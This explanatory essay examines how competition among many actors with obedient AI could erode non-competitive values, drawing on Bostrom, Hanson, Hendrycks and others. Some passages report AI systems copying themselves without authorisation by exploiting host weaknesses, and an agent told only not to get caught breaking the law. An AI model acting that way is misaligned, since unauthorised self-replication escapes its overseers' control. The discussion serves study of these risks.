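# Competition and the erosion of values when many actors control aligned AI

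## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

Value erosion is the lasting loss of what matters through competitive pressure. Dafoe (2020) named it in *AI Governance*, but the idea is older. When many independent parties compete, and some of what they care about slows their growth, wealth and power may drift towards the parties that care about fewer things. Economists and philosophers have applied this idea to space settlement, minds that could copy themselves and, more recently, AI.

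One version of the worry assumes that alignment research succeeds and every AI system is *aligned* in the narrow sense that it reliably pursues whatever its controller wants. Such a system need not be morally good, since an AI that faithfully enriches a tyrant is also aligned in this sense. This version also assumes that a great many governments, firms and individuals have aligned systems. The worry is that competition among these actors might still erode the things people want for their own sake.

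Suppose two countries have the same land, the same savings and equally good AI that always obeys them, and neither attacks the other. The first spends a fifth of its national income on things its people value for their own sake, such as long holidays, music, care for the very old, preserving a forest that has ore beneath it, and years of public debate before adopting technology that might do harm. The second invests nearly all of that fifth in power stations, chip factories and survey ships. It therefore grows faster and can pay more when both countries want the same stretch of seabed. If this continues for long enough among hundreds of countries, most of the world's wealth may end up with people who spend very little on things like music. They may enjoy music too, but spending less on it than their rivals did helped them become richer.

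### The premises

Written out, the argument needs the following:

1. Many independent actors hold power, each with aligned AI, and none can impose rules on all the others.
2. They want resources that are too scarce to satisfy everyone.
3. They differ in how much their values cost them in growth or strength.
4. Success builds on itself, so that whoever gains wealth, territory or security today finds it easier to gain more tomorrow.
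5. Nothing stops or reverses the process.

If all of this holds for long enough, power moves towards the actors who give up reflection, leisure, moral restraint and whatever else does not help them grow.

A *multipolar future* is one with many independent powers, none of which can bind the rest. Its opposite is a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and a universal moral code that is self-enforcing because its followers favour one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

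The scarcity in this argument can exist without poverty, since two very rich countries can still want the same seabed. The extreme case is the *Malthusian condition*, in which population grows until average income is only enough for bare survival, with nothing left over for pursuits such as music. The argument is much stronger in that case but does not depend on it. Writers on the far future also worry about the *cosmic commons*, the matter and energy in space that no one yet owns, because even perfect respect for existing property would not settle who gets it.

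The worry rests mainly on the claim that pursuing some values puts an actor at more of a competitive disadvantage than pursuing others. *Non-competitive values* are ends whose pursuit uses resources without adding to an actor's power or growth. Examples include leisure, beauty, care for the weak and time spent working out what is good. The label applies better to amounts of these things than to the things themselves. A holiday that sends people back to work rested makes up for the lost work, but an extra month off probably doesn't, so competition threatens the extra month. The opposite extreme is the *power-maximiser*, an actor that wants growth and resources for their own sake. Several authors call it a "locust", a term that somewhat prejudges whether its existence has any value.

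The argument works even if no one is a pure power-maximiser, as long as some actors will give up more than others for an advantage. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thinks this is safe to assume about people alive now. He expects that if they could run as software, at least some of them would make many copies of themselves and happily forgo leisure to get ahead.

The obvious reply is that the music-loving country could save as much as its neighbour for a century and hold its concerts afterwards. This reply relies on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the claim that actors with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. If the claim is true, the worry applies only to values that their holders cannot postpone or set aside.

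"Competition" also covers two different problems. The first is *negative-sum competition*, rivalry that leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative. For example, two states that would both rather build schools may build missiles because the other does. Both states have a reason to want an agreement. The second problem is a power-maximiser, which may have no such reason because it likes the outcome its neighbours dread. The premises above allow either problem, and a treaty that ends the missile race may do nothing about the power-maximiser.

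Competition favors particular values over time only if success builds on itself. If each contest were a coin toss, or if every generation started again from equal shares, no set of values would pull ahead for long. Where advantages do accumulate, competition can change how actors behave before any of them has been eliminated. Bostrom points out that a power that expects its rivals to overtake it may cut its non-competitive spending in advance. The music-loving country might close its orchestras out of fear, decades before it has lost anything.

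The remaining premise is that nothing intervenes. Hanson (2008) argues that which "personalities" prevail among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Nature is a discouraging precedent, since genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination. Restraint within one country is not enough either. A state can tax factories and subsidise orchestras, but Bostrom argues that if this lowers its total output, selection starts again among states.

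Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could stop the process: a world government, strong coordination among many parties without one, and a strong *defence advantage*, meaning that technology makes holding resources much easier than seizing them. With a large enough defence advantage, the first country could keep its forest no matter how fast its neighbour grows.

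### Why obedient AI does not remove the worry

The problem does not end once machines do what people ask of them. In a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why by distinguishing labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. In his example, a parent hires a security guard to protect sleeping children. The guard does the work, the parent's care decides what the work is for, and the children are what the parent cares about. In most jobs today the three are closely linked, because people work for their own ends and largely for their own welfare, but they can be separated.

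The separation matters for the common fear that humans will not be able to compete with AI. Carlsmith thinks that in the long run biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive in almost every kind of work, but human values could still determine what happens. Each person might have an AI agent that fends off threats and earns money for its owner to spend on, say, a garden. The owner does no useful work and loses nothing by that, provided the agent stays loyal and other people respect the owner's claim to what it earns. Alignment secures only the first of these two large conditions.

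Alignment also doesn't change what the owner wants. An agent working for someone who loves gardens has to spend part of its gains on a garden, while an agent working for a power-maximiser reinvests everything in growth. Even if the two agents are equally capable and loyal, the garden-lover falls behind. Moral rules can also put an owner at a disadvantage, since an agent forbidden to lie or steal has fewer options. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra effort or lost performance involved in making a system pursue its intended goal. Even if engineers eliminated that tax, the goal itself could still use up resources that a competitor would put into growth.

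Dafoe reaches a similar conclusion from the study of technology in general. Analysts of AI risk often look for misuse, where someone behaves unethically, or for accidents, where the developers could have foreseen the harm. Dafoe adds structural risk, for harms that are hard to blame on anyone. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl and climate change, and no single person could have prevented either by being kinder or more careful. His account of value erosion starts from the familiar fear that a race will tempt AI developers to cut corners on safety. He argues that intense competition creates the same incentive to sacrifice any other human value that trades off against competitive performance. He suggests privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as present-day examples, but he offers no measurements, so they show what the mechanism would look like without showing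 how strong it is.

The split between labour and values is an idealisation, as Carlsmith admits. People's values change, and the tools and ideas that help them compete may cause some of that change. Bostrom thinks that advanced societies could eliminate accidental copying errors in digital minds, but he is much less confident that they could foresee how growth, enhancement and learning would affect what those minds want. Someone who loves gardens but spends thirty years directing an investment agent may end up caring mostly about the investments. Alignment would not prevent this, because the agent would follow its owner's new wishes as faithfully as the old ones.

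### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls the actors at risk *eudaemonic agents*, meaning agents that keep conscious experience and still do some things for enjoyment, such as growing their own vegetables when buying them would be more efficient. He distinguishes two senses in which rivals might outcompete them. In the first, the rivals gradually obtain everything the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents run out of resources and die out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. In this second case, the first country in the example keeps its forest and its orchestras, and may even get richer every year, but it holds a smaller and smaller share of the world's wealth.

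Bostrom also counts it as a disaster if the eudaemonic agents' share merely shrinks. He doubts that a dwindling minority could hold on to its property forever against much stronger neighbours, who might rob it or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour. Even if it could, he thinks the loss would be enormous, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would have put to more meaningful purposes. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already had. They might settle some new territory, but eventually their more efficient rivals would get there first.

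How convincing this is depends on what one wants from the future. If strangers fill distant galaxies with factories, someone who hopes for secure and decent lives for the people who exist loses little. But the loss is almost total for anyone who thinks a trillion happy lives are vastly better than a billion, and Bostrom's point about lost opportunity fully applies only on something like that view.

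Even then, a falling share is not always bad. Bostrom concedes that non-eudaemonic agents could do good on balance if they increased total resources, and suggests property-owning robots without feelings as a theoretical case. A tenth of an economy that has grown a hundredfold is ten times the entire old one. What matters is how much the eudaemonic agents end up with, compared with what they could have had otherwise. A falling share is most informative about this when the total is limited, as the amount of reachable matter in space presumably is.

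### A future that almost no one would have chosen

Assadi describes the same process in neutral terms. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one where competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result must have large and lasting differences from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, if they had been able to control the outcome. Competition alone does not meet this definition, because people may set it up for a purpose, as when businesses compete for customers or politicians for votes.

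A negotiated compromise does not qualify either. Suppose the two countries split the seabed and agree to cap how much each reinvests. Neither would have drafted this treaty alone, since the first gets a smaller forest than it wanted and the second gets less growth. Assadi still classes the outcome as chosen because it falls within the parties' initial "bargaining range", roughly the set of outcomes that each would accept rather than go without a deal. This seems right, because otherwise almost every budget passed by a coalition government would count as something nobody chose.

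Assadi describes two routes to an evolutionary future. If technological change eventually stalls, the practices that happen to win at that level of technology could stay dominant indefinitely, because no later revolution would displace them. Alternatively, competition could change what actors value. Someone might later gain the power to end the competition and choose a direction, but that person would already have the values that competition had selected.

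None of this settles whether an evolutionary future would be bad. Assadi says explicitly that such a future might be worth choosing, and it amounts to value erosion only if it falls drastically short of what was possible. A future that humanity chooses could also be bad, since on his account humanity would count as choosing even if a small group fixed the goals of all the most capable AI systems.

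The definition also fits the worry better if power-maximisers start out as a few eccentrics, because almost no one would then have chosen a world in which they own nearly everything. It fits less well if they already make up a third of the dominant actors, since many people would then have chosen that world and the rest have lost. Bostrom's lost opportunity could be as large in either case.

In reasoning from his three conditions, Assadi assumes that a world with no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defence advantage could not avoid an evolutionary future. When he turns this into probabilities, he presents it as an assumption that the reader may or may not accept. The premises set out earlier suggest a reason to doubt it, since such a world could still escape if good values slowed growth very little or if early advantages tended to fade.

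### Where the argument comes from

The worry starts with Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which tried to predict how interstellar colonists would behave without first guessing what they would want. Hanson reasoned that if no one could enforce property rights in unsettled star systems, only colonists with the highest sustainable average speed would tend to stay near the leading edge, whatever the others preferred. Bostrom (2004) extended the argument from the frontier to all future minds and asked whether anything we care about would remain. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularized the worry with the image of a god who demands sacrifices, and gave it a general form, the "multipolar trap", in which competitors can get ahead by giving up some other value. Dafoe (2020) brought the worry into AI governance and named it value erosion, Assadi asked what could prevent it,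 and Carlsmith (2025) distinguished races that everyone would like to call off from contests in which those with good values start at a disadvantage. Most recently, Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), posted from a December 2025 talk, imagines a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs. Millidge doubts that competition would remove everything worth having, because he thinks human kindness and friendship are themselves products of harsh competition.

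## How can competition shift power between values?

Natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which involves biology. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), later versions of an individual must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some kinds of individual must spread faster than others (differential growth). The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to machines.

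The music-loving country and its neighbour meet all three conditions. They spend different shares of their income on things like concerts, each keeps roughly the same habits from decade to decade, and the one that invests more grows faster. If any one of these conditions is missing, the process stops. If every country spent the same share, none would gain an advantage by spending less. If each new parliament set the share at random, a country that pulled ahead in one decade would be no more likely than its neighbours to pull ahead in the next.

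Evolution does not require anything to give birth or die. Hendrycks notes that ideas evolve without chromosomes, because people imitate some and drop others. This matters for countries and firms, which can last for centuries without producing anything like offspring.

### Growth, imitation, conquest and changes of heart

Power shifts least noticeably when some actors grow faster than others. In the example of the two countries, this happens without anyone taking anything from anyone else or changing their mind.

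Imitation can spread a practice without spreading the people who invented it. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. After Google's Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, Microsoft survived but replaced its old design with a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Imitation can be less damaging to values than being outgrown, since a country can copy its neighbour's chip factories and keep its orchestras. But if the neighbour is ahead because it has no orchestras, the country would have to close its own to copy that advantage.

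Conquest takes away what an actor already has. Assadi uses the spread of farming as an example. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over territory, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. Under this pressure, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

Lastly, actors may change their own values to keep up. Bostrom expects that some agents who do things for enjoyment could survive a struggle only by losing those inclinations or permanently suppressing them. The two would look alike from outside, but someone who had only suppressed a love of music could return to it if the pressure lifted. Assadi imagines digital minds that competition reshapes to suit their jobs, giving them better concentration, more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. Joy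 and fear might raise output equally well, but the world would be very different depending on which spread.

These routes call for different remedies. Unbreakable defences would prevent conquest, but a peaceful rival could still outgrow its neighbours. Locking in an actor's values would stop them from changing but wouldn't protect the actor from conquest.

### What a spending habit costs

Simple arithmetic shows how far growth alone can shift wealth. Let A be a power-maximiser that reinvests all its income, and let B spend a fraction c of its income on non-competitive values and reinvest the rest. They start with equal wealth and earn the same return, r. A's wealth then grows at the rate r and B's at the rate (1 − c)r. By the time A's wealth has grown by a factor G, B's has grown by G^(1 − c). Dividing one by the other gives

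B's wealth ÷ A's wealth = G^(−c).

The table shows B's wealth as a share of A's for several values of c and G.

| Growth of A's wealth (G) | B spends 1% | B spends 10% | B spends 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 million | 87% | 25% | 6% |
| 10^35 | 45% | about 1/3,000 | 1/10,000,000 |

The bottom row is an illustration, not a forecast. Its figure of 10^35, about 116 doublings, is an assumed stand-in for growth on a cosmic scale. If physical limits end growth much sooner, the upper rows are the relevant ones. If an actor spends a tenth of its income, its wealth relative to A's halves every time A's wealth grows a thousandfold. If it spends 1%, its relative wealth halves only after A's wealth has grown by a factor of about 10^30.

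The formula does not include the speed of growth. A hundred and sixteen doublings have the same effect on the ratio whether they take three thousand years or three million. The return can also fall over time without changing the result, provided it falls equally for both actors. This matters because compound growth cannot continue at a fixed rate forever. Bostrom notes that even if people settled space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially, which is eventually far slower than any exponential. Slower growth delays B's relative decline, and the decline stops when growth stops. If the economy levelled off after growing a thousandfold, an actor that had always spent a tenth of its income would remain half as wealthy as A for as long as nobody took its wealth.

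B also ends up rich. At c = 10% and G = 10^35, it has grown by a factor of about 3 × 10^31.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of equal returns. If A earns 5% a year, B can spend a tenth of its income and still keep pace by earning about 5.6%. Spending 1% of income is equivalent to earning 4.95% instead of 5%, which better management could easily outweigh. So competition among real actors would select for skill, luck and location as well as values, and values that cost very little might make no visible difference for a long time. Luck should tend to average out, though, and rivals can copy good management, while a spending habit slows growth at every level of technology.

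With many actors, the same reasoning gives a rule for the average. Weight each actor by its wealth and take the average fraction of income spent on non-competitive values. Then

change in the average per year = −r × (variance of c) + (average change in actors' own c).

The variance measures how much actors differ. If half the world's wealth belongs to actors who spend 20% and half to actors who spend nothing, the average is 10% and the variance is 0.01. At a return of 5%, unequal growth lowers the average from 10% to 9.95% in the first year. The last term covers imitation and changes of mind, while conquest would add to the victor's growth. The rule is a version of the Price equation, which Hendrycks describes as the central equation for the evolution of traits. The equation doesn't refer to genes, so people can also apply it to wealth.

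### What economists have proved

In the arithmetic above, A wins by never spending anything. Economists who have built fuller models get a less alarming winner.

In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) study a steadily growing economy whose population size depends on economic conditions. They show that in equilibrium everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. The selected agents save at what growth economists call the golden rule rate, which gives the highest sustainable consumption per head. They act as if they gave their distant descendants' welfare the same weight as their own.

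Someone who saves at the golden-rule rate still consumes a great deal. Saving more would leave every generation with less to consume, because maintaining the extra capital would use up more than it produced. The power-maximiser in the arithmetic never meets this limit, since its returns do not fall as it accumulates capital. Which case fits the future better depends on whether there is still room to expand. Circumstances also affect which traits win. Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving* that, in Hansson and Stuart's model, harsh environments select for a stronger preference for saving and work, and lead to sparse populations with plenty of capital per person.

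Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked a related question about investors in "Evolution and Market Behavior" (1992). According to Hanson's summary in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), when offspring inherit their values from a single parent, as in asexual reproduction, selection favours investors who are as patient as possible, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and hold beliefs closer to the truth than anyone else's, and who have logarithmic utility. Investors with logarithmic utility value every doubling of their wealth equally, so they are cautious.

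Caution is the least obvious of these, but an example shows why it helps. Suppose an investor can repeatedly stake any part of its wealth on a fair coin that pays back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. The bet is very profitable on average, but an investor who stakes everything each time is ruined at the first tails. An investor who stakes half doubles its wealth on heads and halves it on tails, so one of each leaves it where it began. Staking a quarter multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.75 on tails, for a gain of 12.5% over the pair. An investor with logarithmic utility would stake a quarter, and over a long series of tosses this almost certainly beats staking any other fixed fraction.

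From this work, Hanson forecasts a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", in contrast to the impatient, risk-taking young men of science fiction. He thinks sexual reproduction favours much less patience, with each generation counting for about half as much as the one before. The forecast therefore depends on how future minds pass on their values.

An investor can be patient, careful and well-informed, as in these results, without being ruthless, and could be saving for a cathedral, a war or the happiness of future generations. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a 2013 argument, which Tomasik (2013) quotes at length in *The Future of Darwinism*. He argues that natural selection rewards patience rather than self-interest. Patient investors accumulate more, people who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it, and political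 factions that care about government a century from now will spend their influence on that instead of on winning today. Christiano expects preferences about what happens to oneself, at least in a narrow sense, to die out eventually.

Tomasik doubts that patience separates altruists from egoists so neatly. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to plan ahead as an altruist. Tomasik also can't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace the corporations and rich people who already strongly influence governments. His doubts seem right up to a point. The economic results give no reason to expect selfishness to win, but they also give altruists no advantage over equally patient tyrants. The clearest losers in those results are people who want to enjoy something now, such as most concertgoers. Whether they could postpone their spending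 is a separate question.

### Does selection act on systems that people design?

Hendrycks thinks natural selection will act on AI, with bad results. He finds all three of Lewontin's conditions for it easy to meet. AI agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Developers copy or modify existing systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before. The agents that do their jobs best will spread. The extent of selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations in one human lifetime.

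He then argues that selection would favour selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. In one of his examples, a careful company gives its AI agent the side-constraint "don't break the law", while a less responsible one gives its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it tends to outperform the first.

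In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's forecast that it will produce selfish machines. Dog breeding meets the conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed the aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. On their account, lions and liver flukes are selfish because no one with foresight chose which of them would reproduce. Hendrycks considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection of little theoretical importance, but Boudry and Friederich reply that his forecast depends on that distinction.

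Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. AI development differs greatly from the standard biological case in several ways. Engineers make large leaps instead of small random changes, and companies borrow from one another so freely that lines of descent become tangled. Most important for Boudry and Friederich, people decide which systems to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They call such systems domesticated, meaning only that humans control their reproduction. A domesticated system could still be dangerous, for example if an army bred it for lethality. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition among them would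 be a grave danger.

Boudry and Friederich address the worry that a competitive market could push developers into breeding bad traits that none of them wanted. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while firms and states competed. Passengers care about crashes, and an airline with a poor safety record can go bankrupt. The security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. This is good evidence that competition need not erode safety, but weaker evidence that it would preserve things like forests and orchestras. Airline passengers pay for safety because their own lives are at risk, whereas many non-competitive values benefit people who are not customers. Regulators also helped make aviation safer, and in a multipolar future nobody can regulate every actor.

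The dispute resumed in 2026. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers a paper by two biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, these programs have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels think some current methods are edging towards ecosystem scenarios, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the successful versions produce new ones. Boudry objects that humans chose the coding tests that decide which versions succeed.

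Müller and his co-authors also argue that a great many people, including hobbyists and criminals, select among openly available models, so the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that AI should be less likely to converge on one type when its selectors want different things. The three authors also worry that people, who bred animals for fur and milk, will breed AI for intelligence and so narrow the gap that lets humans stay in control. Boudry points to chess programs, which decades of selection have made far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chess program has no information about the people who select it.

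Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which existing AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, or copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think they could make an ecosystem possible. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

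According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three authors want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators would first need a measurable test of when a system can evolve. If there were many independent powers, someone would also have to apply the test to all of them.

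If every AI system is aligned, Boudry and Friederich are largely right about the machines, because each one has the traits its controller wants. The worry is then about the controllers. Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". Here the breeders are the governments and firms that control AI, and nobody with foresight is choosing among them. They differ in what they want, tend to keep the same goals, and grow at different rates. In Hendrycks's example, the less responsible company would come out ahead even if both agents obeyed perfectly.

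Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as a marginal case of natural selection, because they grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. That is a reason to distrust analogies between states and lions. The wealth arithmetic doesn't depend on any such analogy, only on owners having spending habits that differ and persist.

### Perfect copies and drifting values

Selection needs variation, and in biology much of the variation comes from copying errors, which are already rare. Boudry and Friederich cite an estimate that at most about one DNA base pair in ten billion mutates each time a complex cell copies its DNA. Digital minds could be copied even more accurately. Bostrom suggests that they could check repeatedly that a copy matches the original before running it, and that engineers could encrypt a self-replicating machine's instructions so that any random change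 would almost certainly destroy it. Assadi adds that AI systems in charge of a civilisation need not age or die, so generational turnover would not change their values. If their goals drifted anyway, someone might reset them to an earlier state.

Bostrom thinks perfect copying would not be enough for a civilisation to keep good values forever, because the starting population already includes some power-maximisers, and error correction preserves their values as faithfully as everyone else's. In the rule for the average, perfect copying removes the random changes in c but leaves the variance unchanged. It may even help selection, since it makes inheritance perfect.

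He expects the power-maximisers in such a population to dominate eventually, even from a small minority, but whether they do depends on how much wealth they start with. With G = 10^35, a power-maximiser's wealth grows about 3,000 times as much as that of neighbours who put a tenth of their income into non-competitive spending, so it overtakes them only if it starts with more than about 1/3,000 of their wealth. If the neighbours spend a fifth this way, it can start with one ten-millionth. If they spend only 1%, it has to start with nearly half as much as they have. A few poor power-maximisers might therefore never matter if faster growth is their only advantage and most people's non-competitive spending is small. Conquest, or minds that multiply much faster than wealth does, could change this.

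Bostrom's other answer is that variation would return even if everyone started out the same, because growth, enhancement and learning can change what minds want. Uploaded minds (software versions of human brains) might also share and recombine mental modules, with unforeseen effects. Preventing such changes entirely might require a static society that bans experiments, enhancement and social reorganisation, which Bostrom regards as undesirable in itself.

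Drift could also work against selection. Bostrom says a population can keep its values despite occasional defections if at least as many people cross over in the other direction. In the earlier example, where actors who spent nothing held half the wealth, unequal growth lowered average spending by 0.05 percentage points in a year. The average would stay the same if the children of power-maximisers took to music often enough to offset this fall. But nothing guarantees such a balance, and a power-maximiser that foresaw this drift would have a reason to leave its wealth to an exact copy of itself.

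Bostrom suggests that a "safety pact" could catch unwanted drift early. Before modifying its own mind, an agent would give a trusted party the power to reverse the change if the agent's earlier self would not have approved. An uploaded mind could appoint a copy of itself. The pact might protect people who fear becoming someone else, but it would not bind anyone who welcomed the change. An agent would also give up some growth whenever the trusted party reversed a change that had made the agent more competitive.

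## Would minds that can be copied end abundance?

Even the actors whose share of wealth shrank in the earlier calculation became very rich. If a country's wealth grows by a factor of 10^31 while its rival's grows by 10^35, its people can still afford as many orchestras as they want, unless its population also grows by a factor of 10^31. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth tends to use up such gains. That hasn't happened over the last two centuries, but several writers on the far future think it could once minds can copy themselves.

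### Malthus's mechanism

Suppose a thousand families farm a valley, and a better plough raises the harvest by half. The families eat better, more of their children survive, and after a generation or two more people work the same land. The best fields are already in use, so each extra worker adds less grain than the one before, and incomes fall. Incomes stop falling when parents can raise just enough children to replace themselves, and by then the valley has more people who are as poor as the families were before the new plough.

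Malthus thought that living standards could not stay high unless people limited births. Bostrom notes that Malthus was less gloomy than his reputation suggests, since he wrote in a later edition that the prospects were "far from being entirely disheartening".

Average income has risen since then because output has grown faster than population. Bostrom gives two reasons why population has not kept up. Most people don't want as many children as they could support, and human reproduction is slow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs about fifteen years before it can have children of its own. Neither reason has much to do with economics, and either could stop applying.

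### Is the present an exception?

Bostrom describes human nature as in "evolutionary disequilibrium" because our desires evolved under older conditions and no longer lead us to leave as many descendants as we could. A man who wanted the most offspring would probably donate to sperm banks as often as possible, but very few men want to. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a direct desire for descendants, or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might produce the same result sooner, through groups that prize large families. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per family for a century. A group of 50,000 people that doubled every twenty years would pass eight billion in about 350 years.

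This projection could fail because children may not keep their parents' habits. If enough of them leave the community or start using contraception, the group stops growing. Hanson considers this objection in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and argues that people also differ in how readily they adopt ideas from outside the family, and that they can pass this trait on too. Over many generations, the families that resisted outside ideas about family size would spread. This seems plausible, but it might take a very long time, and Hanson points out that the recent centuries of rising wealth cover only about a dozen generations. He thought economic growth might soon outrun the fastest rate at which ordinary humans could have babies, in which case incomes would keep rising for as long as that growth lasted.

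Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) argues that the present age of fast growth must be brief. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Hanson calls this age a "dreamtime" because wealth now protects people from the consequences of false beliefs and of values that do not help them survive or reproduce. He expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence, as our distant ancestors did, although he thinks they will be basically happy.

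The number of atoms does not set an exact limit on income, because people can make more valuable things from the same matter. But even if every atom became a trillion times more useful, this would make almost no difference to a gap of 10^2930. The calculation is therefore good evidence that income per person cannot keep growing forever. It does not show that income per person must fall, which would require population to keep growing after the economy has stopped growing. Hanson expects fast-growing groups like the Hutterites to keep population rising unless strong central controls prevent it.

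One commenter on the essay doubted that everyone would be free to have as many children as they liked. The commenter argued that authorities tend to restrict reproduction where it causes them problems, so the future might contain both crowded, poor regions and regions that limit births and stay rich. This is a good objection to the claim that nearly everyone must end up poor. But limiting births would not be enough to keep a region rich, because it would also need to keep out or hold off its more numerous neighbours.

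Assadi gives another reason to think the present is unusual. Technology now changes so quickly that a practice that helps at one level of technology may become useless before it displaces its rivals. Modern experience is therefore weak evidence about a future with little left to invent.

### An economy of copies

Copying would remove both obstacles Bostrom identified. A copied adult needs no childhood or training, and a population of copies would soon consist mostly of those willing to make more copies. Bostrom thinks such a population could double in days or less.

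Hanson imagines that engineers learn to scan and simulate human brains before anyone knows how to build human-level AI from scratch. One of the resulting uploads is a contract lawyer. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and a copy needs $10,000 a year for hardware, electricity and repayments on the loan that created it. This lawyer doesn't especially want more copies of herself, but she thinks a life on $12,000 a year would be well worth living, so she agrees when a lender offers to pay for a copy. The copy easily covers its costs, and so does the next one. Each copy adds to the supply of legal work, and pay falls until it is close to $12,000. Most other lawyers may refuse to work for so little, but then they lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the lawyers who remain are copies of her.

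A single willing upload might keep her wages high by making few copies. Hanson's argument requires only that there be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to do this. They need not be typical, since the population would soon consist mainly of copies of the few people who were both very capable and content with very little. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people, who would be the most likely to repay.

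But Hanson does not expect the winners to copy themselves as often as possible. An upload that made copies for their own sake would multiply for a while and then fall behind, because too many of the copies would earn less than they cost. Selection favours the lineages that earn the highest long-run return on all their investments, including investments in skills and rest. Uploads would keep any leisure that made them sufficiently productive and lose the "frills". This is less miserable than a population that grows until everyone is starving, but it still removes the kind of spending that non-competitive values depend on.

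Hanson worked out the scenario in much more detail in a 2016 book. He guesses that most workers would be copies of about a thousand humans, and that most would barely earn enough to exist while working at least half their waking hours. The economy might double every month or so. Biological humans would live away from the uploads' crowded cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on investment income. The cheap labour that keeps the uploads poor would also support these retirees, because it makes their capital more productive.

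Hanson argued in 1994 that the uploads' falling income per head would not be bad from their own point of view, because they chose to make copies, much as parents choose children over a richer life without them. The cryptographer Hal Finney disputed this in a mailing-list exchange with Hanson in July 2000. Each new copy lowers the wages of all the others, and the upload that makes it has no reason to consider most of that loss. The uploads might therefore prefer a world in which everyone made fewer copies. If so, their competition is negative-sum, and an enforceable limit on copying would help them all.

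A guaranteed income would not solve the problem if copying remained free. Suppose a world with ten million uploads promises every mind $10,000 a year. Its economy produces $100 trillion a year and doubles its output annually, which is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. At first, the uploads' guaranteed income costs a thousandth of annual output. If the uploads double every week, the annual cost exceeds annual output after eleven weeks. This is why Bostrom says that such a programme would quickly go bankrupt even with stellar economic growth.

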